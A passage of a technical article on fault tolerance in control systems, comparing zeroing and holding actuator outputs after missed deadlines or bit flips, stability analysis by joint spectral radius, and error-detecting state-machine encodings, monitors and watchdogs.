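Repeating the strong command pushes the plant further away with every sample. The weak gain leaves most of the deviation in place, so repeating its command keeps reducing the deviation for three more samples before it overshoots. With the weak gain, holding keeps x smaller than zeroing through eleven lost commands, and zeroing is better from the twelfth.

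Other gains fall in between. After n lost commands, the deviation is (1.2 + L)·g with zeroing and (1.2 + L)·g + 5L·(g − 1) with holding, where g = 1.2ⁿ. For gains stronger than about −0.85, zeroing gives the smaller deviation from the first lost command onward. At a gain of −0.6 it does so from the third lost command, and at −0.5 from the fifth. For gains weaker than about −0.34, holding is better however long the outage lasts. The designer therefore needs to know both the gain and the likely length of the outage before choosing.

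The column of zeros is also unrealistic, because it leaves out disturbances. If a steady disturbance adds 0.1 in every sample, x reaches 2.6 after ten zeroed commands.

### Computations that miss their deadline

Researchers in real-time computing also study the choice between zero and hold, because a control program can miss its deadline. Each run of the program, called a job, should finish before the next sample begins. If interrupts or other programs delay it past that point, the actuator has no new command. Vreman, Cervin and Maggio (2021), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Control Systems*, include resets after hardware faults among the causes of missed deadlines. They also cite a survey in which a significant share of practitioners' systems had blackouts that could last more than ten sample periods.

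The designer has to choose what the actuator receives, again zero or hold, and what happens to the late job. Under the kill strategy, the system stops the late job, undoes its changes to memory and starts a new job. Under skip-next, the late job continues and the system skips the following jobs until the late one finishes. Under queue, the late job continues and the next job waits for it to finish.

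Cervin (2005), in *Analysis of Overrun Strategies in Periodic Control Tasks*, compared skip-next, killing late jobs and queueing on a plant that adds up its commands, with the output held after a miss. The program took one time unit in 80% of its runs and up to two in the others. Skip-next reached the lowest cost, 3.2, with a sample time of one unit. Killing late jobs reached 3.4 with a sample time of 1.6 units. Queueing did best, at 3.6, with a sample time of two units, which is long enough that no job is late. It needs the longer sample time because one late job delays the next.

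Killing the job is the natural choice after a detected upset, because a job that has used a corrupted number should not deliver its result. Skip-next suits a controller that repeats its calculation from saved measurements and needs more than one sample to do so, but the resulting command is based on old measurements.

Killing a late job is harder in practice than in theory. Maggio, Hamann and colleagues (2020) warn in *Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints* that a stopped job may already have changed part of the controller's memory, and that a clean rollback is risky to implement. Seidel, Maggio and Allgöwer (2026) write in *A Controller Synthesis Framework for Weakly-Hard Control Systems* that common operating systems do not kill late jobs by themselves, so the engineer has to add deadline checks and a reset to the program.

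### One matrix for a hit and one for a miss

To find out how many misses a loop can survive, Maggio and colleagues write one matrix for a sample with a valid result (a hit) and another for a sample without one (a miss). They assume that a command computed during one sample takes effect at the start of the next. The loop's state is then a pair of numbers, the deviation x(k) and the command u(k) now in force. For the plant above with a gain of −0.375, a hit gives

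x(k+1) = 1.2·x(k) + u(k)

u(k+1) = −0.375·x(k)

After a miss under hold and kill, the first line stays the same and the second becomes u(k+1) = u(k). As matrices, with a semicolon between the rows, these are

A_H = [1.2, 1; −0.375, 0]

A_M = [1.2, 1; 0, 1]

For zero and kill, the last entry of A_M is 0 instead of 1. Multiplying the matrices in order gives the effect of any sequence of hits and misses. Without misses, the deviation shrinks by about 39% per sample in the long run. (The gain of −1.2 would not work here at all, because the one-sample delay makes the loop unstable even without a miss.)

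If every second sample is a miss, zeroing lets the deviation grow by 6.5% every two samples. The controller's gain is too weak to control the plant with half its commands missing, so zeroing cannot guarantee stability even when misses never occur twice in a row. With holding, the deviation still shrinks by about 3% over each repeated cycle of five misses and one hit.

Holding does not always tolerate five misses in a row, however. If three hits follow each run of five misses, the deviation grows by 26% per cycle, and with four hits it grows by 19%. With five or more it shrinks again. The extra hits do harm because they give the controller time to build up a strong correction, which it then holds through the next outage. A controller can therefore pass a test of one repeating pattern and still fail under another, so the designer has to check every pattern that the limit allows.

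### The joint spectral radius

If at most n misses can occur in a row, any history of the loop breaks up into blocks of up to n misses followed by a hit. The possible blocks are

Σ = {A_H, A_H·A_M, A_H·A_M², …, A_H·A_Mⁿ}

where the matrix on the right acts first. The joint spectral radius of Σ is the fastest average growth per block that any ordering of these blocks can sustain. Formally,

ρ(Σ) = lim max ‖P‖^(1/μ) as μ → ∞

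where P runs over all products of μ blocks, and ‖P‖ is the most that P can stretch a starting state. If ρ is below 1, every allowed sequence of hits and misses brings the plant back to its target. If ρ is above 1, at least one sequence makes the deviation grow without limit.

No algorithm can decide in every case whether ρ is below 1, but software can usually calculate close lower and upper bounds on it. The designer starts with n = 1 and raises n until the upper bound reaches 1. The previous n is the number of consecutive misses the loop is guaranteed to tolerate. If the lower bound also exceeds 1, some sequence is certain to destabilise the loop.

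Maggio and colleagues applied the method to two plants. One is an unstable model resembling a Segway, sampled every 10 milliseconds. The other is an electric steering motor for cars, sampled every 10 microseconds.

| Output and job strategy | Guaranteed misses in a row, Segway-like plant | Guaranteed misses in a row, steering motor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero, kill | 1 | No limit |
| Zero, skip-next | 1 | 17 |
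| Zero, queue | 1 | 1 |
| Hold, kill | 5 | 2 |
| Hold, skip-next | 2 | 1 |
| Hold, queue | 0 | 0 |

For the Segway-like plant under hold and kill, the bounds leave six and seven misses undecided, and at eight some sequence certainly fails.

Holding does better in one column and zeroing in the other. Vreman and colleagues suggest holding for controllers with an integrator and say zeroing may be safer for unstable plants, but the unstable plant here does better with holding because of the gain. The plant's main deviation grows by about 10.5% per sample, and each command removes only about a quarter of it, so a repeated command is still useful several samples later.

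Zeroing can go on indefinitely because the steering motor settles without any commands. However, it settles by only 0.23% per sample, and without valid commands it never delivers the current that the steering system needs. The paper's printed controller gain for this motor also appears to make the loop unstable even without any misses, so the numbers in that column probably come from a different gain.

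### Limits within a window, and nonlinear plants

If the only limit is on consecutive misses, a new run of misses can start after a single hit. The designer can often guarantee more, such as at most one miss in any three samples. Researchers call systems with such limits weakly hard. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* extends the joint spectral radius to these systems and tests a slow industrial process with a proportional-integral controller and a sample time of half a second.

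| Output and job strategy | Guaranteed limits on misses |
| --- | --- |
| Zero, kill | 1 in 3 |
| Hold, kill | 1 in 3, and 2 in 6 |
| Zero, skip-next | 1 in 2, and 2 in 5 |
| Hold, skip-next | 1 in 2, and 2 in 6 |

The differences are small, and the tests did not prove any of the other limits unsafe, because every lower bound was below 1. A guarantee for one limit also holds for any stricter limit, so a loop that is safe with at most one miss in three samples is also safe with at most one in ten.

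These matrix methods require a linear plant. Postoyan and Nešić, in *Time-triggered control of nonlinear discrete-time systems*, give a limit for nonlinear plants that covers zeroing, holding and other rules. Their method tracks the error between the values in use and the up-to-date ones. It needs two numbers: L, here the factor by which that error can grow in a sample without an update, and λ, which is larger the less the error disturbs the plant. Starting from φ(1) = λ, the designer repeats

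φ(k+1) = λ·(φ(k) − 1) / (φ(k) − 1 + λL²)

until φ drops below 1. The last k before that is the longest safe interval between updates. With λ = 4 and L = 0.8, φ takes the values 4, 2.16, 1.25 and 0.35, so an update must arrive at least every third sample and the loop can lose two commands in a row.

If L is less than 1 − 1/√λ, there is no limit on the length of the gap. Postoyan and Nešić note that this can happen when the controller brings the plant to its target in one step and the actuator outputs zero for missing commands, as in the gain −1.2 column of the first table. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop may stay stable through gaps longer than the formula's limit.

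### Bursts with time to recover

A hardware fault usually causes one burst of misses and then a long period of normal operation. Vreman and colleagues model this as at most m misses in a row followed by at least n hits. They tested the model on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to keep a hinged rod upright, with a sample time of 10 milliseconds.

They compared two tests of stability, one that repeats the same burst and recovery forever and one that allows any mixture of bursts up to length m. With hold and kill, the first test showed isolated peaks, where the loop stayed stable through much longer bursts if exactly 1, 5, 9, 13 or 19 hits followed. The peaks vanished when the burst length could vary. The small example above has the same weakness, since it stays stable when five misses are followed by one hit but not when they are followed by three.

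Killing late jobs consistently allowed longer bursts than skip-next, but neither zero nor hold was better in every case. Vreman and colleagues also measured performance as the expected cost at each sample relative to its normal level. They recorded the peak cost and the number of deadline hits before the cost returned to normal. Across 133 models of industrial plants, the choice between zero and hold affected performance significantly more than the choice between kill and skip-next. This helps with bit flips because the output policy is easier to change than the handling of late jobs.

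### How far the plant strays

A stable linear loop always returns to its target after a finite outage, given enough valid samples. For a single upset, the important measure is therefore how far the plant strays before it recovers, as in Kim and Shin's one-shot test. A tank, for example, can overflow before its level returns to the target.

A stricter test limits the largest distance between the plant's path with misses and the ideal path without them. The number of possible patterns of misses doubles with each sample, so for long periods a computer can only calculate an upper bound on that distance. The bounds below allow up to three misses in a row over 150 samples, and both policies start from the same deviation.

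| Model, with late jobs killed | Bound with zero | Bound with hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electrical circuit | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Steering motor, with a different controller | 13.6 | 12.4 |
| Aircraft pitch angle | 162 | 82 |

Skip-next gives almost the same bounds for the circuit and the motor. For the aircraft, holding halves the bound. With at most two misses in a row, holding has the lowest bound for the aircraft from all 100 starting points, while for the motor zeroing is at least as good from every starting point. The bounds are upper limits on the deviation, not measurements of it, so a small difference between two bounds does not prove that one policy is better.

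Banerjee, Duggirala and colleagues combined the two tests in *A Formal Approach towards Safe and Stable Schedule Synthesis* (2025). They use the loop's required settling time, by which the plant should have reached its target, to derive a limit on misses that keeps the loop stable. Then they choose a pattern of hits and misses that also keeps the deviation within a bound. They prove that if the deviation stays within the bound up to the settling time, it will stay there forever, whereas earlier methods covered only a fixed period. On 15 automotive benchmarks, they report a 21.57% improvement in safety over an earlier method that considered only stability.

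Their aim is to let several control programs share one processor, so the designer picks which samples to miss. The proof could help with planned repairs, such as rewriting memory at regular intervals. But a particle can strike at any time, so an unplanned upset still needs a bound that covers every possible starting time.

### Controllers designed for missing commands

The controllers in the case studies so far were designed on the assumption that every sample would bring a new result. Seidel and colleagues instead calculate the gains for a known limit on misses and a chosen output policy. One version uses a single set of gains, and the other switches between sets according to the recent pattern of hits and misses. They tested both on a real Furuta pendulum with a sample time of 5 milliseconds and compared them with two ordinary controllers, the pendulum's original one and a standard optimal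 design.

Each setting had 100 runs of about two minutes, in which the program missed a deadline whenever the limit allowed. The table gives the average share of time the rod stayed within about 11 degrees of upright.

| Strategy and limit on misses | Original | Standard optimal | New, fixed gains | New, switching gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero, kill, 7 in 10 | 96% | 18% | 95% | 97% |
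| Hold, kill, 3 in 5 | 82% | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| Zero, skip-next, 3 in 5 | 79% | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| Hold, skip-next, 3 in 5 | 13% | 13% | 99% | 99% |

Holding works almost perfectly for this pendulum once the gains allow for it, although it looks like a poor choice with ordinary controllers. The new gains follow the pattern of the worked example. With kill, the fixed gain on the rod's angle is 0.55 for zeroing and 0.14 for holding, compared with 0.375 in the original controller. These gains are not strictly comparable, because both new controllers also subtract a multiple of the last command (1.08 times for zeroing and 0.37 times for holding), but holding clearly needs gentler commands. The switching version for hold and kill raises its gain from 0.16 to 0.36 as up to three misses accumulate.

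More misses did not always make control worse. Under hold and kill, the standard optimal controller kept the rod upright 52% of the time when the program missed every deadline it could, but only 23% of the time when it missed each of those deadlines with probability one half. Irregular outages can disrupt a control loop more than regular ones. The switching controller's figures for hold and skip-next are identical at both miss rates, which suggests a copying error.

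This method suits frequent misses better than rare upsets, because a controller with gentler gains reacts more weakly to every disturbance, even if no outage ever occurs. Switching between sets of gains avoids part of this drawback but needs more memory. The zero-and-kill version has 36 sets of four gains, or 144 constants that a particle can corrupt.

Other functions may also use up a loop's tolerance for misses. *REPOSE* (2026) fits security checks into control programs that can afford to miss some deadlines, and starts a check only when a program behaves abnormally. If a loop can lose two samples in a row and a security check uses one, only one is left for a restart after an upset.

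### What a guarantee assumes

The matrices describe a known linear plant whose actuator can carry out any command, but real actuators have limits. If the actuator in the worked example cannot push harder than 0.5, no command can bring the deviation back once it passes 2.5, because it then grows by more than 0.5 per sample. With a gain of −0.375, the deviation passes 2.5 at the seventh lost command with zeroing and at the eighth with holding. A stability guarantee from the linear model would not reveal this, so the designer also needs a limit on deviation.

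Every guarantee also assumes a maximum outage length. For late jobs, engineers can often derive it from the processor's schedule. For an upset, it comes from the time needed to detect the error and recover, and the margins are small. Seventeen misses of the steering motor last 170 microseconds, and five misses of the Segway-like plant last 50 milliseconds, but that plant would miss 50 samples during a half-second restart. An age limit on a held command can restrict how long it is held, but the controller still has to resume computing in time.

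The third assumption concerns the controller's memory. In the miss matrices of Vreman and colleagues, the controller's state stays unchanged during a miss. Maggio and colleagues treat the integrator as part of the plant, so their analysis updates it even when the controller does not run. Vreman and colleagues point this out and correct it. A controller that restarts with its memory cleared needs a different matrix, with zeros where the old state would carry over, and it may tolerate a different number of misses.

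The stability guarantee holds for any starting values, so a linear loop recovers even if a bit flip corrupts the integrator, provided that the program and its constants are intact. A bound on deviation depends on the starting values, however, so it no longer holds if a flip has changed the integrator from 40 to 8.

The calculations also leave out the wrong commands that a controller may send before it notices a flip. The designer has to add a third matrix for these commands or detect the flip before the controller sends any.

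## Whether a state machine can detect that its state is wrong

An output policy takes effect only after a check fails. A numerical controller can at least check the range and rate of change of its state, but a finite-state machine can check only whether its state is on the list of valid states, so it can't distinguish a wrong state on the list from the right one. Whether it can detect a flip depends mostly on which bit patterns represent the states, which design software often chooses.

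### Six states in three codes

Suppose the packaging line from the earlier example has six states and takes one step per 10-millisecond sample. It grips a box with a clamp, opens the glue nozzle for one sample, presses the box shut, releases it and ejects it. The table gives two of its outputs, how many samples each state usually lasts, and three ways of encoding the states.

| State | Clamp | Nozzle | Samples | Binary | One-hot | Distance three |
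| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idle (reset state) | off | off | 50 | 000 | 000001 | 000000 |
| Grip | on | off | 20 | 001 | 000010 | 001011 |
| Glue | on | on | 1 | 010 | 000100 | 010101 |
| Press | on | off | 200 | 011 | 001000 | 011110 |
| Release | off | off | 20 | 100 | 010000 | 100110 |
| Eject | off | off | 9 | 101 | 100000 | 101101 |

Three bits have eight patterns, so the binary code leaves two of them, 110 and 111, unused. These are called illegal states. Each of the six legal states has three bits, so 18 single flips are possible. Only four of them produce an illegal state: Glue and Release can turn into 110, and Press and Eject into 111. The other 14 produce a different legal state, and the machine carries on by its normal rules. If a flip changes Press (011) to Glue (010), the nozzle opens again and the box gets a second dose. A flip from Press to Grip (001) has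 the same result 20 samples later.

The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of bits in which they differ, and the distance of a code is the smallest Hamming distance between any two of its legal patterns. The binary code is weak because its distance is 1, so one flip can turn one state into another. In a code of distance 2, a single flip always produces an illegal pattern. Adding a parity bit to the binary code raises its distance to 2, using four bits in total.

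One-hot code also has distance 2. It uses one bit per state and sets only the current state's bit. A single flip either clears that bit, leaving no 1s, or sets another, leaving two. All 36 single flips therefore produce illegal patterns and are detectable, but the pattern isn't enough to identify the correct state. A pattern with two 1s, for example, could have come from either of the states whose bits are set.

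With distance 3, the machine can also correct the flip, because every pattern one flip away from a legal state is at least two flips away from every other legal state. In the last column of the table, the first three bits are the binary code and the other three are check bits. The fourth bit is 1 if the first and second bits differ, the fifth if the first and third differ, and the sixth if the second and third differ. Suppose a flip changes Press from 011110 to 111110. The first three bits are now equal, so all three check bits should be 0, but the fourth and fifth are 1. Only the first bit is used in exactly those two checks, so the circuit flips it back.

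Berg and LaBel show how to count the bits this needs. With six bits, each state uses its own pattern and the six patterns one flip away, seven in all. Their five-state example therefore needs 35 patterns and the six-state packaging machine needs 42, both within the 64 available. Five bits would be too few for the packaging machine, because its six states would need 36 patterns and only 32 exist.

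| Code for six states | Flip-flops | Possible single flips | Undetected | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binary | 3 | 18 | 14 | 0 |
| Binary with parity | 4 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| One-hot | 6 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance three | 6 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Three copies of binary, with a vote | 9 | 54 | 0 | 54 |

The one-hot machine has twice as many flip-flops as the binary one, so if every flip-flop has the same upset rate, it has twice as many flips. If the machine also spends equal time in each state, it detects nine times as many. If every detected flip stops the line, the line stops nine times as often with the one-hot machine, but no single flip goes undetected.

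Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory compared the codes by injecting faults into an FPGA. According to the Tech Briefs article on their work, the distance-three code had no errors, and a distance-two code with one extra bit had fewer errors than binary. One-hot had the most, which they attributed to its many flip-flops. This is consistent with the table, because a code can detect a flip without correcting it. The engineers recommended the distance-two code as the best compromise and the distance-three code for critical uses.

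Some rules for high-reliability circuits ban one-hot state machines because these have more flip-flops that can be hit. NASA Office of Logic Design's *Design Guidelines and Criteria for Space Flight Digital Electronics* argues against a blanket ban because one-hot encoding makes every single-bit flip detectable, while plain binary does not. *FT-Pilot* (2026) lists one-hot encoding among the widely used protections for control logic.

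Double flips, which a single strike on a logic gate can cause, are harder to handle. In the distance-three code above, 90 double flips are possible, and in 54 of them the correction circuit would move the machine to a wrong legal state. If the circuit only detects errors, the same code catches all 90. OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, uses distance three this way. According to *SYNFI* (2022), a fault in its state bits will very probably send the machine into a terminal error state. Stopping suits OpenTitan because it is designed to resist attackers who cause faults on purpose. On a packaging line where most errors are single flips, it is better to correct them and keep running.

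### Lock-up

In the usual one-hot circuit, a state's flip-flop turns on when the machine leaves the preceding state and stays on until the condition for moving on is met. If an upset clears the only 1, no active state is left to turn on the next flip-flop, so the register stays at 000000, the clamp stays open and the line stops. Six of the 36 single flips do this. The other 30 set a second bit, so the machine is in two states at once and may, for example, press and glue at the same time.

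A machine that can't leave an illegal state by itself is locked up. Intel's *State Machine HDL Guidelines* warns that a design in an illegal state will probably not work correctly again until the next reset. A lock-up in 000000 has the same effect on the actuators as zeroing with no time limit and no alarm.

The NASA guidelines require designers of critical machines to analyse all 2ⁿ patterns of an n-bit register, including those that no state uses. Radiation, a disturbance on the power supply or a static discharge can put the register into any of these patterns. Intel's *Device Configuration User Guide* (2025) describes another cause, in which one part of a chip starts working slightly before the rest. A one-hot machine that spans both parts can then copy its 1 into the next flip-flop while the previous flip-flop is still frozen, and so begin with two 1s.

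A state machine that uses every bit pattern has no illegal states, so it avoids this kind of lock-up. For example, an eight-state machine encoded in three-bit binary has a defined next state for every pattern. But with no illegal patterns to detect, the designer would have to add a separate checker to catch errors. The NASA guidelines point out that upsets can hit the checker too, and that the machine and checker together will again have lock-up states.

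### What "safe state machine" options insert

Designers write state machines in a hardware description language, which synthesis software translates into gates. A final branch that sends any unexpected state back to Idle often has no effect. The software determines which states the machine can reach in normal operation, finds that 110 and 111 are not among them, and deletes the branch as dead logic. Intel's *Safe State Machine* explains that the software may also delete any flag the designer added to report an illegal state. In VHDL, the branch covers only the states the designer has named, not every bit pattern, because the language does not specify how the software will encode the states.

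Chip makers therefore offer an option that inserts recovery logic after this clean-up. AMD's *Vivado Design Suite User Guide* (2023) calls the option FSM_SAFE_STATE and lists four values for it.

| Value | Response to a single flip | Effect if the flip hits during Press |
| --- | --- | --- |
| auto_safe_state | Corrects the state, using a distance-three code | The clamp stays closed and pressing continues |
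| reset_state | Detects the flip, using a distance-two code, and goes to the reset state | The clamp opens on a half-pressed box |
| power_on_state | Detects the flip in the same way and goes to the power-on state | The same, if the machine powers up in Idle |
| default_state | Goes to the state in the program's default branch | Depends on the state the designer wrote there |

Intel's option can only force the machine back to its reset state, and it ignores any default branch the designer wrote. Without the option, a machine's behaviour in an illegal state is undefined.

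Each of these options for the state register is also an output policy, because the actuators receive whatever the new state commands. In the packaging machine, a return to reset opens the clamp and closes the nozzle, as zeroing the outputs would. In a machine whose reset state runs a pump, it would start the pump. Neither manual includes this among the factors to consider when choosing an option. AMD's default_state comes closest to an explicit output policy, because the designer can add a separate Fault state with chosen outputs, such as clamp on, nozzle off and alarm lamp lit.

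Sometimes the design software makes this choice for the designer. According to Intel's *Quartus® Prime Pro Edition User Guide* (2025), the software automatically applies the return to reset to every machine of six or fewer states on Stratix 10 chips, to guard against uneven start-up. The packaging machine would qualify unless it had a seventh state.

Berg and LaBel call the term "safe" state machine a misnomer. The automatic jump responds only to illegal patterns, so in binary code it would miss 14 of the packaging machine's 18 flips. The jump can also abruptly switch off something that should stay on. Other state machines that work in step with the faulty one fall out of step, because they get no signal that it has jumped. Berg and LaBel accept the automatic jump for machines in which a wrong sequence cannot cause a system failure, or when it comes with a detection flag that reaches all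 the logic that needs it. Because the software may delete a hand-written flag, they point designers to tools that insert the jump and the flag together.

AMD's logic also waits until the next clock cycle to put the machine into a good state, and until then the outputs follow the illegal pattern. Suppose the one-hot machine turns on the clamp when the Grip, Glue or Press bit is set, and the nozzle when the Glue bit is set. 14 of the 36 flips make at least one of these outputs wrong for a cycle. If the clock runs at 100 megahertz, that lasts 10 nanoseconds, too short to move a valve. But if the machine steps once per sample, a flip in the Glue bit releases a full dose. To prevent this, the designer can let the illegal-state check switch the outputs directly, as in the output gating described earlier.

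### Whether the protection survives

Synthesis software can weaken even a carefully chosen encoding. The OpenTitan work tested this on the state machine that controls an encryption circuit. With the intended distance-three code, an attacker needed three simultaneous faults to skip a state, but only two after aggressive optimisation. *Understanding Tool Synthesis Behavior and Safe Finite State Machine Design* (2021) examines the default behaviour of three synthesis tools and concludes that designers must analyse upset handling on the circuit the tool produces after optimisation.

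The software may also copy a state flip-flop to make the circuit faster, with each copy driving a different part of the chip. An upset in one copy then puts one part of the circuit in a different state from the rest, so the clamp logic might be in Press while the nozzle logic is in Glue. The NASA guidelines note that an ordinary simulation does not show these copies, so the designer has to look for them in the synthesis report.

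Correction has a timing problem as well. A particle can strike at any point in the clock cycle, and the correction circuit needs time to work out the right state. If the correction circuit and the next-state logic together take 4 nanoseconds of a 10-nanosecond cycle, a flip in the last 4 nanoseconds may affect the next state before it is corrected. The flip-flops can then capture a mixture of old and new values, so the NASA guidelines warn against simply attaching a Hamming code and correction circuit to a finished machine. Zheng, Katanyoutanant and Le conclude in *Safe and Efficient One-Hot State Machine* that no design can fix every such upset, but that shortening the slowest path through the logic improves the odds. A test that flips bits only at clock ticks can't reveal this problem.

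### How late detection spoils a hold

In the examples so far, every detected flip was detected immediately. Many checks are slower, and a slow check can leave the controller with no correct output to hold. Suppose the packaging machine encodes its states in binary and is in Grip (001). Just before sample 10, a flip changes the state to Eject (101), which is also a legal state. A separate monitor finds the error three samples later, just before the machine sends its command for sample 13.

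| | Sample 8 | Sample 9 | Sample 10 | Sample 11 | Sample 12 | Sample 13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State in the register | Grip | Grip | Eject | Eject | Eject | Eject, alarm |
| Clamp command sent | on | on | off | off | off | ? |
| Correct command | on | on | on | on | on | on |

A one-place output register contains only the command from sample 12, which is wrong, so holding would keep the clamp open. With a buffer of the last four commands, the machine can go back to the command from sample 9 and close the clamp again. As with the robust integrator's buffer, if detection comes d samples late, the buffer must store at least d + 1 commands. The monitor must always report the error within d samples, so d must be the longest possible latency, not the average.

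The same rule applies to saved copies of the state. If the machine saves a copy every T samples, it needs d/T copies, rounded up, plus one. *Recomputation Enabled Efficient Checkpointing* (Akturk and Karpuzcu, 2017) describes a case in large computers where an error occurs just before the second copy is saved and is detected just after, so the newest copy is corrupt and the computer must return to the first. Two copies are enough as long as the latency d is no longer than T.

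If the latency has no firm limit, no buffer is completely safe. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, calculate the risk that every saved copy is already corrupt. With k copies, a saving interval T and a latency that follows an exponential distribution with mean μ, the risk after an error is at most

e^(−(k−1)·T/μ)

If the mean latency is three samples and the controller saves a copy every sample, the bound is 37% with four copies and 5% with ten, and it takes 22 copies to get below 0.1%. A buffer sized for the mean latency is therefore far too small.

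Even with enough copies, the machine must identify a good one. *Soft Errors Detection and Automatic Recovery based on Replication* (2020) describes a program that restarts from the newest copy and, if the same error comes back, tries an older one. A supercomputer has time for several attempts, but a controller may have a command due in 10 milliseconds. Aupy and colleagues also analyse a better arrangement, in which the computer checks the state immediately before saving it. The newest copy is then always good if the check catches every error. A state machine with a parity bit would test the parity before each copy. This test catches single flips in the register, but not a legal state that the machine reached by a wrong route.

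### Monitoring the sequence

A monitor can find some wrong legal states from the order in which they occur. The packaging machine should either stay in its state or move to the next one in the cycle, so a monitor that stores the previous state can flag any other change, such as Press to Glue. This catches 11 of the 14 flips that binary code alone misses. The remaining three look like normal steps: Idle to Grip, Glue to Press and Release to Eject. Glue to Press only shortens the dose, but the other two make the machine grip a box that isn't there or eject one that it has not released. To catch them, the monitor must also check that the condition for the step was met, for instance that a sensor has detected a box.

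Tanaka, Uezono and colleagues (2025), in *In-Situ Hardware Error Detection Using Specification-Derived Petri Net Models*, built such monitors for four circuits: an image-recognition step called a convolution, an image blur, AES encryption and a router that passes data between parts of a chip. Their main method uses Petri nets, which model sequences of events. A net has places that hold tokens, and an event may occur only if every place leading into it has a token. The event then moves the tokens to the places that follow it. Tanaka and colleagues used each circuit's specification to find events that must happen in a fixed order, such as "start, fetch data, finish", and turned them into small nets. An event that occurs out of order raises the alarm.

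The nets were tested with two kinds of simulated fault, a bit flip in a control register and a disturbance of the control inputs like one a failed neighbouring circuit would cause. The percentages cover only faults that led to a wrong result or kept the circuit from finishing properly.

| Circuit | Register flips detected | Average delay | Input faults detected | Average delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
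| Convolution | 99.5% | 108 cycles | 99.9% | 2.5 cycles |
| Image blur | 88.0% | 53 cycles | 96.3% | 102 cycles |
| AES encryption | 95.3% | 3.8 cycles | 99.9% | 1.0 cycle |
| Router | 95.4% | 7.8 cycles | 47.8% | 153 cycles |

The reported range is 48% to 100%, and the low end comes entirely from the router's inputs. The router handles many patterns of traffic, so a disturbed input often produces a sequence that would be correct for some other message. A flip from Idle to Grip is hard to detect for the same reason.

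Tanaka and colleagues tried a second method, which records every pair of successive states in error-free simulations and then flags any other pair. It did better than the nets in some circuits and worse in others. Much depended on which signals were monitored. For the blur, one choice of signals caught 98.7% of the failures from input faults and another caught 1.9%.

Duplicating the control registers and comparing the copies is simpler and may be better for detecting flips in the state register. It catches every single register flip, and in the convolution circuit it added about 2% to the chip area, compared with 9% for the full set of nets. But duplication caught none of the input faults, because both copies receive the same wrong input and still match. Voting among three copies fails for the same reason. Sequence monitors are therefore most useful for errors that come from outside the machine.

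Their delays are short for a plant. The convolution circuit runs at up to 118 megahertz with its monitors, and at that speed 108 cycles take less than a microsecond. The slowest version of the second method needed over 8,000 cycles on average, or about 70 microseconds. A controller with a 10-millisecond sample would usually receive the fault signal before its next command. If the machine took only one step per sample, however, a delay of 108 steps would last more than a second, and a buffer for holding would need over a hundred places. None of the four circuits controls a plant, so the percentages indicate what sequence monitoring can achieve but don't predict how it would perform in a valve controller.

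### Watchdogs

A watchdog timer can detect a machine that has stopped producing events, which a sequence monitor that waits for the next event can't do. The designer gives each state a maximum duration, and the timer raises the alarm if the machine exceeds it. Press normally lasts 200 samples, so a limit of 250 would leave some margin. If the one-hot machine locks up in 000000 at the start of Press, the alarm comes 250 samples, or 2.5 seconds, later, and the clamp is open the whole time. A hold would need 251 stored commands and would restore one from before Press began. A watchdog therefore works better with a fixed safe output and a reset than with a hold.

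The Italian particle detector on the CSES-02 satellite, launched in June 2025, combines several of these protections. *Control and read-out of the HEPD-02 tracking system onboard CSES-02 satellite* (Bartocci, Battiston and colleagues, 2025) describes the detector's control board, which is built around an FPGA. The state registers use a Hamming code with four data bits and three check bits, which corrects single flips automatically. A separate circuit continually reads the FPGA's configuration memory and rewrites any corrupted part. A state machine may still get stuck in an invalid state, so it can set error flags that the instrument's main computer monitors. The main computer can then reset the logic or reload the whole FPGA. A small processor on the same chip has its own watchdog, which resets it if its software freezes.

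Bartocci and colleagues expect less than one upset in ten years on the whole board, so the flight is unlikely to test how well these layers work together. The detector can also tolerate a reset of its state machine, which loses some measurements, whereas a reset in an actuator's controller changes what the plant receives.

### Zeroing, holding and reset on the same machine

No published experiment appears to compare zeroing with holding on state machines hit by bit flips. The comparison below is reasoned from the packaging machine, not measured. It assumes that one of the 300 samples in a cycle is invalid, that the machine detects this before sending any output, and that under zeroing and holding it repairs its state in time for the next sample. The invalid sample can fall at any of the 300 positions in the cycle, and the table shows at how many of them each output would be wrong in that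 sample.

| Policy | Clamp wrong | Nozzle wrong | State afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 221 | 1 | Correct |
| Hold | 2 | 2 | Correct |
| Return to reset | 221 | 1 | Idle, wrong in 250 positions |

The clamp is a level output, meaning that it stays on or off for many samples. It is on for 221 of the 300 samples, and zeroing is wrong in all 221. Holding is wrong only in the first sample of Grip and the first sample of Release, where it closes or opens the clamp 10 milliseconds late. Neither delay is likely to matter.

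The nozzle command is a pulse, so holding the last output can stretch it, as in the earlier glue example. Zeroing the output avoids this. But if the Glue sample itself is invalid, both policies leave the nozzle closed, and the box gets no glue unless the machine repeats the state.

Resetting the machine gives the same outputs as zeroing during the invalid sample, but the machine then loses its place in the sequence. After a flip during Press, the clamp stays open and the machine waits in Idle with a glued box in front of it. If the box sensor is still on, the machine starts again and glues the box a second time. A reset would be harmless in a machine that can start its work over, such as one that steps through a calculation and has not yet sent anything to an actuator.

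On these counts, the designer should hold the clamp, zero the nozzle and restore the state from a distance-three code or a checked copy. However, the counts give every wrong sample equal weight, and some may be worse than others. If an operator's hand could be in the clamp, opening it is the safe response to any fault, because 221 needless openings do less harm than one clamp that stays shut.

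## Evidence from flight-control computers

Most of the comparisons so far come from calculations and laboratory plants, but there is also evidence from real flight-control computers. NASA and Honeywell exposed one to a neutron beam while it flew a simulated Boeing 737, and investigators have examined two airliners that pitched down in service without a command from the pilots.

### The Recoverable Computer System

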